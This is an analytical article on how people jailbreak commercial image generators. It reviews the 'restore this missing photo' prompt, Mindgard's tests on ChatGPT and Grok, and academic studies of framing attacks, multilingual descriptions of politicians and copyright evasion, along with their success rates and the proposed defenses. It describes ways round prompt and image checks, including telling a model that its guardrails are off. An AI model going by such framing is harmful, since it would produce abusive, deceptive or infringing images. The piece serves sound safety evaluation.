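The first factor is the chance that this original, once damaged, would look like y. The second is how plausible the original is given only the user's description. If y is a portrait with a scratch across it, the first factor is practically zero for almost every picture except that portrait without the scratch, so the user's description hardly matters. If there is no photo, the first factor drops out and only p(x | f) remains, so the content depends entirely on the framing and on what the model learned in training.

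A blank white image can have the same effect. If the model treats it as a completely faded photo, every original fits it equally well, so again only the framing makes some originals more likely than others. Image generators don't calculate this formula, but it explains why changing a word or two can matter much more here than in a real repair.

On June 8, Android Authority reported trying the joke on both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. These were the results:

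| System | Nothing attached | Blank white image attached |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept replying that there was no image | Invented unsettling scenes |
| Gemini | Invented pictures, most of them fairly harmless | Returned the blank image |

Each system correctly handled the case that the other got wrong. A system that checks only whether the user has uploaded a file will detect a missing photo but not a blank one. ChatGPT's replies may have resulted from OpenAI's first patch or from ordinary variation between accounts and attempts. The Italian report describes the same outcomes and apparently took them from Android Authority, so the two articles count as one test.

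The original prompt also discouraged the model from asking questions. Android Authority suspects that this instruction, combined with the demand for a picture, caused the failure. The Italian report cites a Rivista AI analysis with a similar explanation, that the instruction keeps the model from detecting the missing photo before it responds. This is a reasonable guess, because the model should ask about a missing photo, but neither article reports a test of the prompt without the instruction.

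When Android Authority asked ChatGPT about one of the pictures, the chatbot called it a hallucinated scene, meaning one that the model had made up and presented as real. It also agreed that it should have reported that there was nothing to recover. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated the explanation afterwards, in reply to a leading question.

It is also unclear which part of ChatGPT invents the picture. The language model may write a description of the missing photo and pass it to the image model, or it may pass on only the user's request, so that the image model invents the content. In the first case, a check on the description could catch a forbidden scene before the image model draws it, whereas in the second, the invented content first appears in the finished picture.

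### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts that refer to an image the user never provided. The Indian Express reports that the company is working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image instead of making one up.

That would be a good fix for the joke prompt. It would be easy to implement, because the system can tell whether the user has uploaded a file, and it wouldn't block any legitimate requests. It would also help people who forgot the attachment.

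Blank uploads would still need a separate test, and badly damaged photos are even harder to handle. Any restorer has to invent something when part of a face is gone. As the damage gets worse, more possible originals fit what is left, and the framing gradually gains influence. ChatGPT would need a threshold for when a photo is too damaged to restore. Setting it too low would turn away people with water-stained family albums, but raising it too far would let the user's description determine most of the picture.

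OpenAI's explanation covers why ChatGPT invented a scene instead of asking for the missing photo, but not why forbidden pictures reached the user. OpenAI's documents describe a check on finished images, as Malwarebytes notes, though some of Mindgard's critics assumed there was none. Either that check didn't run on Mindgard's pictures or it ran and let them through.

### Whether the prompt asked for the content

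Much of the argument online was about whether Mindgard had any reason to be surprised. Critics pointed out that the altered prompt described the missing picture as graphic or violent, so the model had only supplied what the user asked for. One critic compared this to searching the web for gore. Mindgard's defenders replied that the first prompt in its series hadn't mentioned any type of content, and only the later versions did.

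Published accounts of the wording differ too. Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told the BBC that the prompt did not specify the content. In its July post, Mindgard again wrote that it had not asked for the subject, but acknowledged telling the model that its guardrails were off and that it could generate without restriction. Malwarebytes wrote that the technique worked by persuading the model that the original picture was extremely graphic, which is closer to the critics' account.

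These accounts can all be true, since Mindgard used more than one version of the prompt and describing a photo is not the same as requesting its content. But the distinction matters little, because a user who says that a photo is graphic and asks to have it back has told the model roughly what to draw.

Even when there is no photo, a short description can make a forbidden picture much more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that about one picture in 10,000 would be forbidden if the prompt gave no hint. If a vague remark that the photo is odd is 50 times as likely to accompany a forbidden picture as a permitted one, Bayes' rule raises the forbidden share to about 0.5%. If calling the photo graphic is 10,000 times as likely, the share rises to about 50%. Neither remark mentions a person, an act or a place. Mindgard can therefore be right that it didn't specify the subject, even if its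 critics are right that the prompt largely determined the category.

Telling the model that its restrictions are off is an intermediate case. It doesn't describe the photo, but people seldom say this about a harmless picture, such as one of a lighthouse, so it probably also makes a harmless image less likely.

The critics' explanation doesn't account for every result. According to The Indian Express, Mindgard found that even the original prompt produced many highly sexualized images. Android Authority, which doesn't sell security testing, judged one of the pictures Gemini generated too extreme to publish. The original prompt hinted that the photo was strange but didn't describe it as violent or sexual. So even unaltered, it could sometimes produce disturbing images, at least on Gemini, although nobody has measured how often.

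If the critics are right about the altered wording, OpenAI's prompt check looks worse, because a prompt check can look for statements that a photo is graphic or that the rules no longer apply. The more openly Mindgard's prompt described the content, the less excusable the check's failure to block it. Either way, the pictures count as the product of a jailbreak.

The wording affects who gets hurt. Some critics saw no clear harm, since anyone who wants gore can find it online. Others replied that people with traumatic memories might come across such pictures without warning. That concern applies mainly to the original prompt, which people copied expecting a laugh, because few would type Mindgard's version by accident.

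### The same prompt on Grok

Mindgard found on June 11 that the prompt also worked on Grok. It reported this to xAI the next day and received an automated reply. About a month later, it made the findings public, sharing them first with Axios, which calls Grok's developer SpaceXAI. The company did not respond to Axios' request for comment and has not explained what went wrong or said whether it changed anything.

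Axios reviewed the prompt and a video in which it still worked on Grok the weekend before the story ran. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually produce a forbidden picture.

Both sides may be right. A prompt that works on 5% of independent tries will be refused ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Ten straight refusals rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%, and Axios did not report how many times it tried. Mindgard's answer is compatible with any number of refusals, so it can't be tested unless the company publishes a success rate, which it hasn't done for either Grok or ChatGPT.

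Grok's earlier record makes the claim believable. Malwarebytes cites a test in which reporters got sexualized images from Grok for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. The reporters were not testing the missing-photo prompt, but their figures include failed attempts.

Mindgard wrote that the prompt and its variations work on various other models, but Grok is the only one it discusses in detail. Garraghan told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people. This would require a picture or description of the person, so the input would no longer be completely missing. Mindgard has not published a demonstration of such a deepfake using this prompt.

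Axios found Grok's images more stylized than ChatGPT's. Mindgard compared Grok's images to studio productions and described ChatGPT's as more realistic, amateur-looking and degrading. The prompt's framing can't explain this difference, because both systems received essentially the same prompt. Garraghan suggested that the companies had trained their models on different material. Still, a request to repair a personal photo may well favor the look of a snapshot, since framing usually affects style as well as content.

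The image checks offer another possible explanation. If Grok's check catches realistic violence more reliably than stylized violence, the pictures that get past it will be mostly stylized, whatever the model tends to draw. The restyling experiment by Qu and colleagues suggests that some checks have this weakness. Mindgard could not have seen pictures that the checks withheld, and it chose which of the others to publish, so its examples don't reliably show what either model usually produces.

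### How far the evidence goes

Mindgard sells the kind of testing its post recommends, and critics dismissed the findings as marketing. They also mocked the emotional tone of the first post, in which the researcher Jim Nightingale described being in tears. Neither complaint is evidence that the pictures were fake. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that the BBC reviewed examples that GPT-5.4, a model behind ChatGPT, had produced from the modified prompt. OpenAI did not dispute the story, though it had every reason to if the story was false. It said that it had investigated the trend and added safeguards.

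It is therefore reasonable to accept that the altered prompt got forbidden pictures out of ChatGPT, but how often it did so is unknown. The BBC looked at examples and Axios at a video, and neither appears to have produced such a picture itself. Some commenters who tried the prompt on ChatGPT reported that it replied that there was no image. Mindgard could have obtained the handful of pictures it published whether the prompt works on half of all tries or on one in 200, but the higher rate would be a much more serious failure of the safeguards.

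The lack of a success rate also weakens Mindgard's diagnosis of the patch. Because a minor variation still worked, the company concluded that OpenAI had apparently added a fairly simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendencies. That may be correct, but the output varies from one try to the next, so a new wording can seem to defeat a patch by chance. Suppose the old wording fails ten times out of ten and the new wording succeeds three times out of ten. Even if the wording makes no difference, three successes in twenty tries will all come from the new wording about one time in ten. Mindgard would need to run both wordings many more times to show that OpenAI had blocked one and missed the other.

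Nightingale also argued that the pictures reveal what is in the training data. He wrote that one generated person must be based on someone real or on a compilation of real victims. Critics asked why OpenAI hadn't removed such material, and others replied that the collections are too large to screen completely. The *No Safe Dose* experiment makes some connection with unsafe training data plausible. But a model can also combine separate things it learned from harmless photographs, from films or from news coverage, and the finished picture doesn't show which happened. Nightingale would need a matching photograph from the training data to trace a generated person to a real one, and OpenAI doesn't publish that data.

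## Five kinds of framing tested on commercial generators

Mindgard published pictures but did not say how many attempts had failed. A group of academics, most of them at the University of Nottingham, had already counted successes for a wider range of framings. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how people with no technical skill talk their way past the safeguards of chatbots and image generators, but gives success rates only for text. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, which the same group published in April 2026, reports success rates for five kinds of framing on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen.

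Much of the earlier research on jailbreaking image generators used software to search for working prompts. The April study used prompts in ordinary language that anyone could type, so its results are direct evidence of what framing can do by itself.

### What each framing disguises

Mustafa and colleagues assume a system with two prompt checks and an image check. The first prompt check looks for forbidden words. The second, which they call semantic, is meant to identify what the request means. This description is rough because companies don't publish the details, and it probably fits older products better than ChatGPT, where a language model processes the request.

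Artistic reframing presents a restricted figure as part of a work of art, typically by invoking a famous work, a historical style or a symbolic meaning. The prompt may mention the figure fairly openly and disguise only the purpose. This framing targets the semantic check, since a model that has learned to allow nudity in art may too readily allow a request described as art. Pseudo-educational framing targets the same check by presenting the request as a medical diagram, an information poster or a documentary picture.

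Lifestyle and fashion description hides the restricted element in a long account of clothes, rooms or a subculture, without claiming any exemption, so that the semantic check gives that element too little weight.

Material substitution describes a body as an object made of inanimate material. This avoids the usual words for skin and nakedness, so a keyword filter has nothing to match, but the shape in the picture may stay the same. In 2025 Mustafa and colleagues classed it as obfuscation, along with misspellings and codes.

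Ambiguous-action framing gives an innocent explanation for an object or gesture that looks threatening. It targets both the semantic check and the image check, because the finished picture implies violence but may not show any.

These categories overlap. A prompt for a nude statue in a classical style could count as artistic reframing or as material substitution, and the researchers give no rule for deciding. Differences in results between the two categories may therefore depend partly on how the researchers sorted their prompts.

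The study has no category for drawings by unskilled artists. The nearest is artistic reframing, since both describe the picture as a certain kind of artwork and both would have to influence the check that evaluates meaning. Placing amateur framing there is an inference, and the fit is loose because a reference to a famous painting appeals to an exception that many policies make for art, while a request for a child's scribble merely sounds harmless. Amateur framing also resembles lifestyle description, where words about style take up most of the prompt and can change the content as a side effect. The success rate for amateur drawings would therefore have to be measured separately from the rate for artistic reframing.

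### The success rates

The researchers used the public interfaces with their default safety settings. They apparently made 150 attempts with each framing on each system, or 3,000 in all. The table gives the share of attempts they counted as successful, with an average for each framing:

| Framing | Gemini | Sora | Grok | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | 71.33% | 74.00% | 73.67% | 69.33% | 72.1% |
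| Artistic reframing | 62.00% | 66.67% | 69.33% | 59.67% | 64.4% |
| Ambiguous action | 59.33% | 62.33% | 63.00% | 58.67% | 60.8% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | 50.00% | 54.67% | 56.67% | 52.00% | 53.3% |
| Lifestyle and fashion description | 50.67% | 49.33% | 54.00% | 51.33% | 51.3% |

Every framing succeeded about half the time or more on every system. Framing mattered much more than the system. Average success rates varied by 21 percentage points across the five framings, but by only about 5 points across the four systems, from 58.2% for Qwen to 63.3% for Grok.

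With 150 attempts, sampling error alone is about eight points in either direction, so small differences between systems may be due to chance. Even the gap of nearly ten points between Grok and Qwen on artistic reframing would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The order of the framings is more convincing because it is almost the same on all four systems. The only exception is Gemini, where the bottom two switch places by a single attempt.

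Material substitution may lead the other framings because it removes the words that trigger the checks, or because the systems allow pictures of statues. Only the first explanation would point to a fault in the safeguards.

Mustafa and colleagues write that systems typically block direct requests for unsafe content, but they also give no baseline success rate for the same subjects without the framing. The 51% rate for lifestyle description would show a large effect if plain requests succeeded 5% of the time, but hardly any effect if they succeeded 45% of the time.

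The choice of prompts could matter just as much. In 2025 the group drew its image categories from prompts that had already worked, and several of its published examples reappear in the April study. The researchers say only that the 150 attempts used various prompts that fit the category. They don't say how many different prompts they used or whether they fixed the list before testing. If they reused prompts they knew worked, the rates show how reliably a good prompt works once someone has found it. That is still useful to a developer, because people share such prompts online. But it would not support the claim that everyday users can do this with little effort, because the figures would leave out the effort of finding the prompt.

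### Where the 74.47% comes from

In the abstract, the researchers report an attack success rate of up to 74.47% "across all tested models and attack categories", but that number comes from a separate test on Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, and not from any commercial system. In that test, they compared their five framings with six automated attacks.

The figure is the best-of-four success rate for material substitution, measured with an automatic checker called Q16. Best-of-four means that a prompt counted as successful if at least one of four images succeeded. With one image per prompt, the rate was 54.95%. Two other checkers gave best-of-four rates of 73.55% and 66.89% for the same framing.

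The difference between one image and four is informative. If every image had the same independent 54.95% chance of success, four images would produce at least one success

1 − (1 − 0.5495)⁴ ≈ 96%

of the time. The actual rate was more than 20 points lower, so some prompts must work far more reliably than others.

Q16's role in the measurement is unclear. The researchers count an image as successful only if it contains unsafe content and gets past the safety checks, but they name Q16 and the other two checkers as the tools for measuring success. If Q16 served as the safety check, it rated the successful images safe, so a person or another tool must have rated them unsafe. If Q16 was instead used to detect unsafe content, then 74.47% is the share of prompts for which it flagged at least one image, and a system that used Q16 as its image check would have blocked those images. Automatic checkers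 also make mistakes, as Riccio and colleagues found with museum nudes.

The highest commercial rate, 74.00% for material substitution on Sora, is close to the headline rate of 74.47%, but the headline rate is not for a commercial product and the two numbers measure different things. The researchers don't specify how many images counted as one attempt on a commercial system, and they describe the judging only as a mixture of existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection".

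Depending on the checker, 21% to 35% of single images from Stable Diffusion counted as successes for artistic reframing, compared with rates of 60% to 69% for the commercial systems. It would be surprising if products with layers of safeguards failed about twice as often as an old open model. One attempt on a commercial system may have returned several images, newer models may follow elaborate descriptions more faithfully, or the judges may have applied a lower threshold to the commercial pictures. The study does not show which of these explanations apply.

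### Errors in the tables

The table's averages are wrong for all five framings, both for single images and for sets of four. For artistic reframing on Stable Diffusion, the three best-of-four rates are 63.41%, 53.21% and 44.12%. Their average is 53.58%, but the table gives 50.25%. The largest error is for lifestyle description, where the table gives 35.54% instead of 45.53%.

All ten errors understate the framings' success compared with the individual results, which suggests carelessness rather than exaggeration. The researchers may have updated the results without recalculating the averages. The averages for the six automated attacks are correct, and those rows exactly match the Stable Diffusion 1.5 nudity results in *PLA* (2025), so the group evidently copied them instead of repeating the tests. However, Mustafa and colleagues say in the text that they used version 1.4. If so, the table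 compares attacks on two different versions.

Four of the 20 success rates for commercial systems don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 150 attempts. A rate of 62.33% would mean 93.5 successes, and 73.67%, 63.00% and 59.67% also give counts ending in a half. One innocent explanation is that two people judged the pictures and the researchers averaged their counts, which would produce a half whenever the counts differed by an odd number. Mustafa and colleagues don't mention doing this. Half a success hardly changes a rate, but without an explanation readers can't be sure what the researchers counted.

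The names of the systems are also inconsistent. Grok appears in the results but is missing from the list of models tested. For "Qwen 2", the list cites a technical report on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that interprets images but doesn't generate them. "Sora" could mean the video model or the still-image generator that was available through the same product. Sora was best known for video, but Australia's eSafety Commissioner includes AI-generated images among Sora's uses, and OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) covers both ChatGPT and Sora and refers to GPT-4o's image generation.

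Mustafa and colleagues give neither the version of Grok nor the dates of their tests, and both could change the result considerably. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that in January 2026, Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on the social network X. AI Forensics also found people in minimal attire in about half of a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made on X around the New Year, but in fewer than 10% by January 13–14.

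Researchers can no longer settle the question for Sora by repeating the tests, because OpenAI closed the product on April 26, 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

These faults don't overturn the main result. Correcting the averages raises them, and no plausible rounding error would reduce a rate of 60% to 6%. Many of the group's prompts probably did produce pictures that the researchers considered unsafe. The exact rates and the ranking of the companies are much less certain.

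### Whether a nude statue breaks the rules

A more serious problem is that the developer's content policy may have allowed images that the researchers considered unsafe. Many of the prompts concern nudity in art, and marble nudes are common in museums. A prompt that produces an image of one is a jailbreak only if the policy forbids it.

Google has changed the wording of its policy, which remains open to interpretation. An older version excluded work created for artistic purposes from the ban on sexually explicit content. An artistic nude therefore fell outside the ban, but now it depends on an exception. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* are more specific about which images are prohibited. They rule out pornography, graphic sexual acts and "sexual body parts in an explicit manner", then add that context matters, including artistic context. An ordinary statue would probably be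 allowed, but a pornographic scene would probably be prohibited even if it were carved in stone.

OpenAI's Model Spec bars erotica but makes an exception for art. OpenAI's 2025 guidance for ChatGPT and Sora lists examples of forbidden pictures, including non-consensual intimate imagery, but doesn't mention nudity itself. In *Launching Sora responsibly*, the company explained that it had made its rules for video stricter than those for still images because of Sora's realism, motion and sound, and that its safeguards tried to block sexual material at creation. The uncertainty about what "Sora" means therefore matters, because the same statue might have been acceptable as a picture but not as a clip.

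xAI is the most permissive of the three. Elon Musk wrote that Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, in a statement that appears in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. On March 12, 2026, he put the rule more broadly and declared that Grok's image generator allows whatever an R-rated film may show, according to Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*. If Grok draws a bare-chested marble figure, it is doing what its owner intends.

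The researchers seem to have judged all the pictures by one standard, even though the companies' policies differ. Their definition of success refers to restricted or unsafe content, not to any particular company's policy. If they had applied each company's own rules, many nudes that counted against Gemini or Sora would not have counted against Grok, yet Grok has the highest average success rate of the four. In the 2025 version, they described the results of material substitution as "NSFW or borderline" (NSFW means not safe for work), and whether a borderline picture counts as a success depends on the standard used.

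The measured rate of unsafe images can depend heavily on whether suggestive images count. In *Safety Evaluation of Google's Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025), a small test of Gemini, two people rated 21 images from 24 attempts as safe, suggestive or explicit. They rated 12 as suggestive and 7 as explicit, so the unsafe rate is 90% if both groups count and 33% if only explicit images do. If the same proportion of unsafe images, 7 in 19, were explicit among the successes for material substitution, counting only those would lower the average success rate from 72% to about 27%, which would still be a serious weakness. This is an illustration and not a corrected result, because the proportion comes from a tiny test with different prompts.

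If all the statues were permitted, the 72% success rate would be the share of acceptable requests that the systems fulfilled, and the remaining 28% would include requests from artists and students whom the safeguards had wrongly turned away. A developer who tried to reduce the success rate to zero would then be making the product worse.

Reworked paintings raise the same question unless they show a real person. The study's published example of artistic reframing includes a space for a person's name. A nude of a real person made without consent violates OpenAI's rules in any style, and it is still humiliating if it copies a famous composition. Musk's allowance for Grok covers only imaginary adults. The restrictions X announced in January 2026 also concern pictures that undress real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Such pictures would be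 clear jailbreaks, but Mustafa and colleagues don't report how many of their successful artistic reframings involved a real person.

The same doubt applies to images without nudity. Gemini's guidelines on violence are aimed at gratuitous or shocking scenes, such as those with excessive blood and injuries. A figure who merely looks threatening would not normally break that rule, although the researchers may count the implied threat as unsafe content. Likewise, an educational exception is meant to allow pictures such as a proper anatomical poster. Of the five framings, lifestyle and fashion description has the weakest claim to an exception and the lowest average success rate. That fits the idea that the systems were partly applying their policies, though it doesn't prove it.

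Some permissiveness is deliberate. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behavior described moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm. By that standard, blocking an image of a nude statue of nobody in particular is a much lower priority than blocking one of a recognizable person in the same pose.

Material substitution would fail most clearly if the system ignored the material. If the prompt describes a stone figure and the system draws lifelike skin instead, the framing has served only to get the request past the prompt check. Mustafa and colleagues write that the results "often retain visually unsafe characteristics", but they don't count how many still looked like objects.

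### Judging intent and comparing the prompt with the picture

Mustafa and colleagues recommend that prompt checks consider intent in context, not just keywords. A check can estimate what picture a prompt would produce, even though it can't verify the user's purpose. It could restate the subject without the references to art, teaching or fashion, then decide whether the policy allows that subject in the stated setting. This should help most against lifestyle description, where the restricted detail is present but easy to overlook. It would help less with a statue, because the check would identify the subject correctly but still need a rule for artistic nudity.

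The second recommendation is to compare the system's interpretation of the prompt with the finished image. This would catch a supposed statue with human skin, or a supposed medical poster with no educational content. The monitor described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card comes close to this.

However, a picture can match its prompt and still be unacceptable, as when a system faithfully draws a forbidden detail from the middle of a long fashion description. When the action is ambiguous, reading the prompt could even make the image check worse. The check may release the picture because the prompt gives an innocent explanation, but someone who later comes across the picture online sees only the threatening scene.

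A safer rule would let a framing excuse a picture only if viewers can see that framing in the picture itself. Visible stone could count in favor of a nude figure, and clear labels could count in favor of an anatomical drawing, but a story that exists only in the prompt would not count. The rule would still have to exclude real people, because showing someone as a marble statue doesn't mean they consented to the picture.

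The researchers also suggest red-teaming with plain-language prompts like theirs and training systems on the results. This is probably the easiest proposal to adopt, because writing the prompts takes no special software. The researchers didn't test any of their proposals. Measuring only the attack success rate would be a poor test, since a filter that blocked every statue would score perfectly against material substitution. Developers would need to test each disguised request alongside a plain version and a legitimate request, such as a museum's request for a classical nude, and measure wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks.

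## Describing people and characters without naming them

Most of the framings that Mustafa and colleagues tested change the apparent purpose of a request. A user can also leave out a person's or character's name and describe them closely enough for the image model to draw them anyway. A study of political images measured this in the most detail, and also counted how often ChatGPT fulfilled the same requests in plain English.

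### Political images on three versions of ChatGPT

In *PC²*, Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 requests for realistic pictures of 36 public figures in invented political scenes. Of these, 121 asked for the person with a charged object or gesture, such as an extremist flag, and the other 119 asked for the person with a written slogan, for example about disputed territory. The researchers tested the requests in November 2025 through ChatGPT's web interface, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all passed requests on to the same image model, gpt-image-1.

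ChatGPT refused all 240 requests in plain English. The researchers then replaced the names and charged terms with indirect descriptions and spread the parts of each request over several languages. For comparison, they mixed languages at random, and also put each whole request into a single language connected with its subject. These were the success rates:

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
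|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, with names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Descriptions in one relevant language | 18.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| Descriptions in a random mix of languages | 27.9% | 25.4% | 31.7% |
| Descriptions in a chosen mix of languages | 86.3% | 68.3% | 76.3% |

An attack counted as a success only if ChatGPT produced an image, the image kept the sensitive meaning and the person was recognizable. Five people judged the results. The January 2026 version of the paper had counted any image as a success, but its success rates were the same. Either every image ChatGPT produced also met the stricter definition, or the researchers had applied that definition from the start without describing it.

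Because the baseline was 0%, almost all of the 68% to 86% must come from the change in wording, which makes these results easier to interpret than those of Mustafa and colleagues. But the researchers tuned the mix of languages separately for each version of ChatGPT, so the rates are for a prepared attack. The random mix is a better guide to what an unprepared user might achieve, and it still worked more than a quarter of the time.

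The image model was the same throughout, so the differences between the columns probably come from the language models and safeguards around it, or from the tuning. The newest language model was not the safest. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the success rate for slogans rose from 50% to 79%, while the rate for objects and gestures fell from 86% to 74%. Slogans were the harder kind of request only for the two older models, although Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* describes them as harder in general.

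Success also varied with the country involved. On GPT-5.1, it ranged from 50% of the 40 requests related to Germany to 88.5% of the 26 related to the United Kingdom. One possible reason is that Nazi symbols are recognizable in any language, but both groups were small.

Choi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on December 2, 2025, and to OpenAI ten days later. OpenAI has since replaced the image model and published its own results for political content, so these rates apply to ChatGPT in late 2025.

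### Why a check can miss what the image model draws

These pictures are harmful because of what they combine. A president is an ordinary subject, and so is an extremist flag in a history lesson, but a realistic picture of the president waving that flag falsely implies that the president supports extremism. A blocklist of 36 names and 100 symbols produces 3,600 possible pairs, most of them harmless or even expected, such as a leader with the national flag. A filter that checks only for names and known pairings must either block far too much or miss every unlisted combination. It also has nothing to match when a prompt describes people without naming them.

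The image model has to put the parts together in order to draw the scene. Identifying a person from a description works like a guessing game. If d is the description and i a possible identity, then

P(i | d) ∝ P(i) × P(d | i).

Suppose a model can draw 10,000 famous people, and each clue fits one in ten of them. Four independent clues then leave one person on average, even though no single clue identifies anyone or needs to be sensitive.

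A good prompt check can also identify a person from a description. When Choi and colleagues gave ChatGPT a vague English description, it drew an anonymous man. When they made the description more detailed, ChatGPT refused, apparently because the check could now identify the person. These were single examples, not measured rates, but they show that an attacker needs a description clear enough for the image model to draw the person and too obscure for the check to identify them.

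Spreading a request over several languages makes it harder for a safety check to recognize. Choi and colleagues argue that developers train safeguards mainly on English and other widely used languages, and that a topic that is highly sensitive in one country may be unremarkable in another. They add that a check has trouble connecting a person described in one language with a symbol described in another. To support this, they plot numerical representations of the prompts, and the altered versions lie far from the originals. This is weak evidence because the plot doesn't show how OpenAI's own check represents a prompt.

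The table is better evidence. Putting the same descriptions into one relevant language reduced the success rate to 14–18%, so the mixture of languages accounts for most of the effect. But the meaning of the mixed requests must have been available somewhere in the system, because ChatGPT drew the right people doing the right things. The safeguards failed to apply the rule to that information.

### Translating the request and checking the picture

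Choi and colleagues tested the single-language version as a countermeasure, and it blocks most of the attacks. A developer could apply it to a copy of the prompt that only the prompt check reads. The image model would still receive the original, so people who legitimately write in several languages would notice little difference.

The remaining attacks have to be caught by checking the generated picture. The researchers tested LlavaGuard, an open model that checks images against a written policy, on the 207 pictures the attack had obtained through GPT-4o. Under its usual policy, LlavaGuard flagged 33 of them. It often assessed objects separately. For example, it described a politician giving a Nazi salute in front of a crowd as a person in a suit waving a hand, and classified the picture as safe. The researchers then added a rule to the policy about combinations of political figures and sensitive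 contexts. Without retraining, LlavaGuard flagged 99 of the 207 pictures (47.8%) and wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless images.

Together, translation and the improved image check reduced the success rate to 11.67%. If the two safeguards had failed independently, only 7% to 10% of the attacks would have succeeded, depending on the language model. Attacks that get past translation therefore also seem somewhat harder for the image check to catch. Even so, the combination stops most attacks, and the image check raises few false alarms.

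### The copyright tests of 2024

The same principle had already worked on protected characters and brands. In *Automatic Jailbreaking of the Text-to-Image Generative AI Systems*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked four commercial systems for well-known products, logos, characters, artworks and buildings by name. ChatGPT blocked 84% of these requests, including all of those for characters, while Midjourney, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot blocked 11% to 17%.

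The researchers then had software write detailed descriptions that avoided the names. ChatGPT now blocked only 11% of requests overall and 5% of those for characters. In an evaluation with 63 participants, 76% of the resulting images counted as infringing. If that share applies to the images ChatGPT produced, about 68% of the requests (0.89 × 0.76) led to an infringing picture. But the participants were not copyright lawyers, and they all agreed on only ten images.

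The fall from 84% to 11% also exaggerates the effect of description. Kim and colleagues counted a described item as blocked only after about five refusals, including refusals of reworded versions. If each try had the same independent chance of being blocked, a chance of about 64% would produce five refusals in a row 11% of the time. If the simple requests had only one try each, the fair comparison would be between 84% and roughly 64%.

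A later version of the study, *Automatic Jailbreaking of Text-to-Image Generative AI Systems for Copyright Infringement*, leaves out buildings and gives different figures. ChatGPT's block rate falls from 96.25% to 6.25%, and 73.3% of the images count as infringing. The introduction still gives the old figure of 84%, which may be why it continues to circulate.

This version also reports results for each part of the attack separately. For characters and artworks, ChatGPT blocked every simple request and 47.5% of requests with optimized descriptions. The block rate fell to 7.5% only after the researchers added further instructions, including a false claim that the user was designing something original. Because that claim is a form of framing, the best-known result for description depends partly on framing.

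*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the open model Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of 50 popular characters when the prompt gave their names, and still drew about 48% from descriptions of around 60 words that left the names out. Two generic words were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario, so a user could get a picture of him without intending to. The most effective words tended to be those that often appear with a character's name in picture captions, which is consistent with the model having learned the association from its training data.

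OpenAI used prompt rewriting to keep protected characters out of DALL·E 3's pictures. When He and colleagues simulated it with OpenAI's instructions, the rewriter removed Mario's name but kept his distinctive clothes and facial hair, producing the kind of description an attacker would want. They recommend combining rewriting with negative prompts, which steer an image model away from listed features. They also measured how well the result still matched the user's general request, because a system could avoid Mario simply by never drawing a plumber.

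Other defenses helped only partly. In the later version of the ChatGPT study, rephrasing every description raised the block rate from 5% to 30% for characters, but only from 10% to 15% for artworks. In the first version, comparing each finished image with the protected original stopped about 70% of violations, but the developer must have the original. Models that researchers had altered to remove R2-D2, Monet or Van Gogh still partly reproduced them from descriptions.

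Kim and colleagues noted that GPT-4o, then newly released, seemed more vulnerable than GPT-4. No published test appears to have repeated their measurements on the current ChatGPT, so neither 84% nor 11% should be taken as its performance today. They also found no open tool that could tell a protected work from a similar one. *CopyJudge* (2025) addresses that gap by having several models that read images debate whether two pictures are substantially similar, following the steps of a court's test. If the pictures are too similar, it rewrites the prompt. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, combined prompt rewriting and negative prompts with instructions for the model to reason about the request. All three researchers work for the reinsurer Munich Re, which has an interest in the cost of infringement.

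### Hiding the subject and changing how the request reads

Describing people without naming them hides who the subject is, while framing by style changes how the system interprets a request whose subject is still visible. If a user asks for a scribble of a named politician, the prompt check only has to determine whether the style makes the picture acceptable. If the user describes the politician without a name, the check may not recognize the subject and so may never reach that step.

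The two problems therefore need different fixes. A check can handle a description by identifying the person or character and then applying the usual rule, but a scribble or a marble nude requires deciding what the rule should allow.

Unlike attacks that rely on style, describing a person or character without naming them works only if people recognize the subject in the finished picture. A check that recognizes famous faces and characters in images could therefore catch it, regardless of the language of the prompt. The check would need a list of people to protect, but the list could mostly be limited to well-known people, since an image model can usually draw only them from a description.

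A user could combine the two methods by describing a politician and asking for a crude drawing. Viewers may recognize the politician from a haircut and a tie even when face recognition software does not. Neither group of researchers tested this combination, and the drawings would be of little use for deception.

### What a blanket block costs satire

Choi and colleagues found a defense that cut the attacks' success rate to zero on all three versions. At the start of each conversation, they told ChatGPT not to make realistic images of real people if the request involved extremist symbols, actions the person had not performed, or damage to a reputation.

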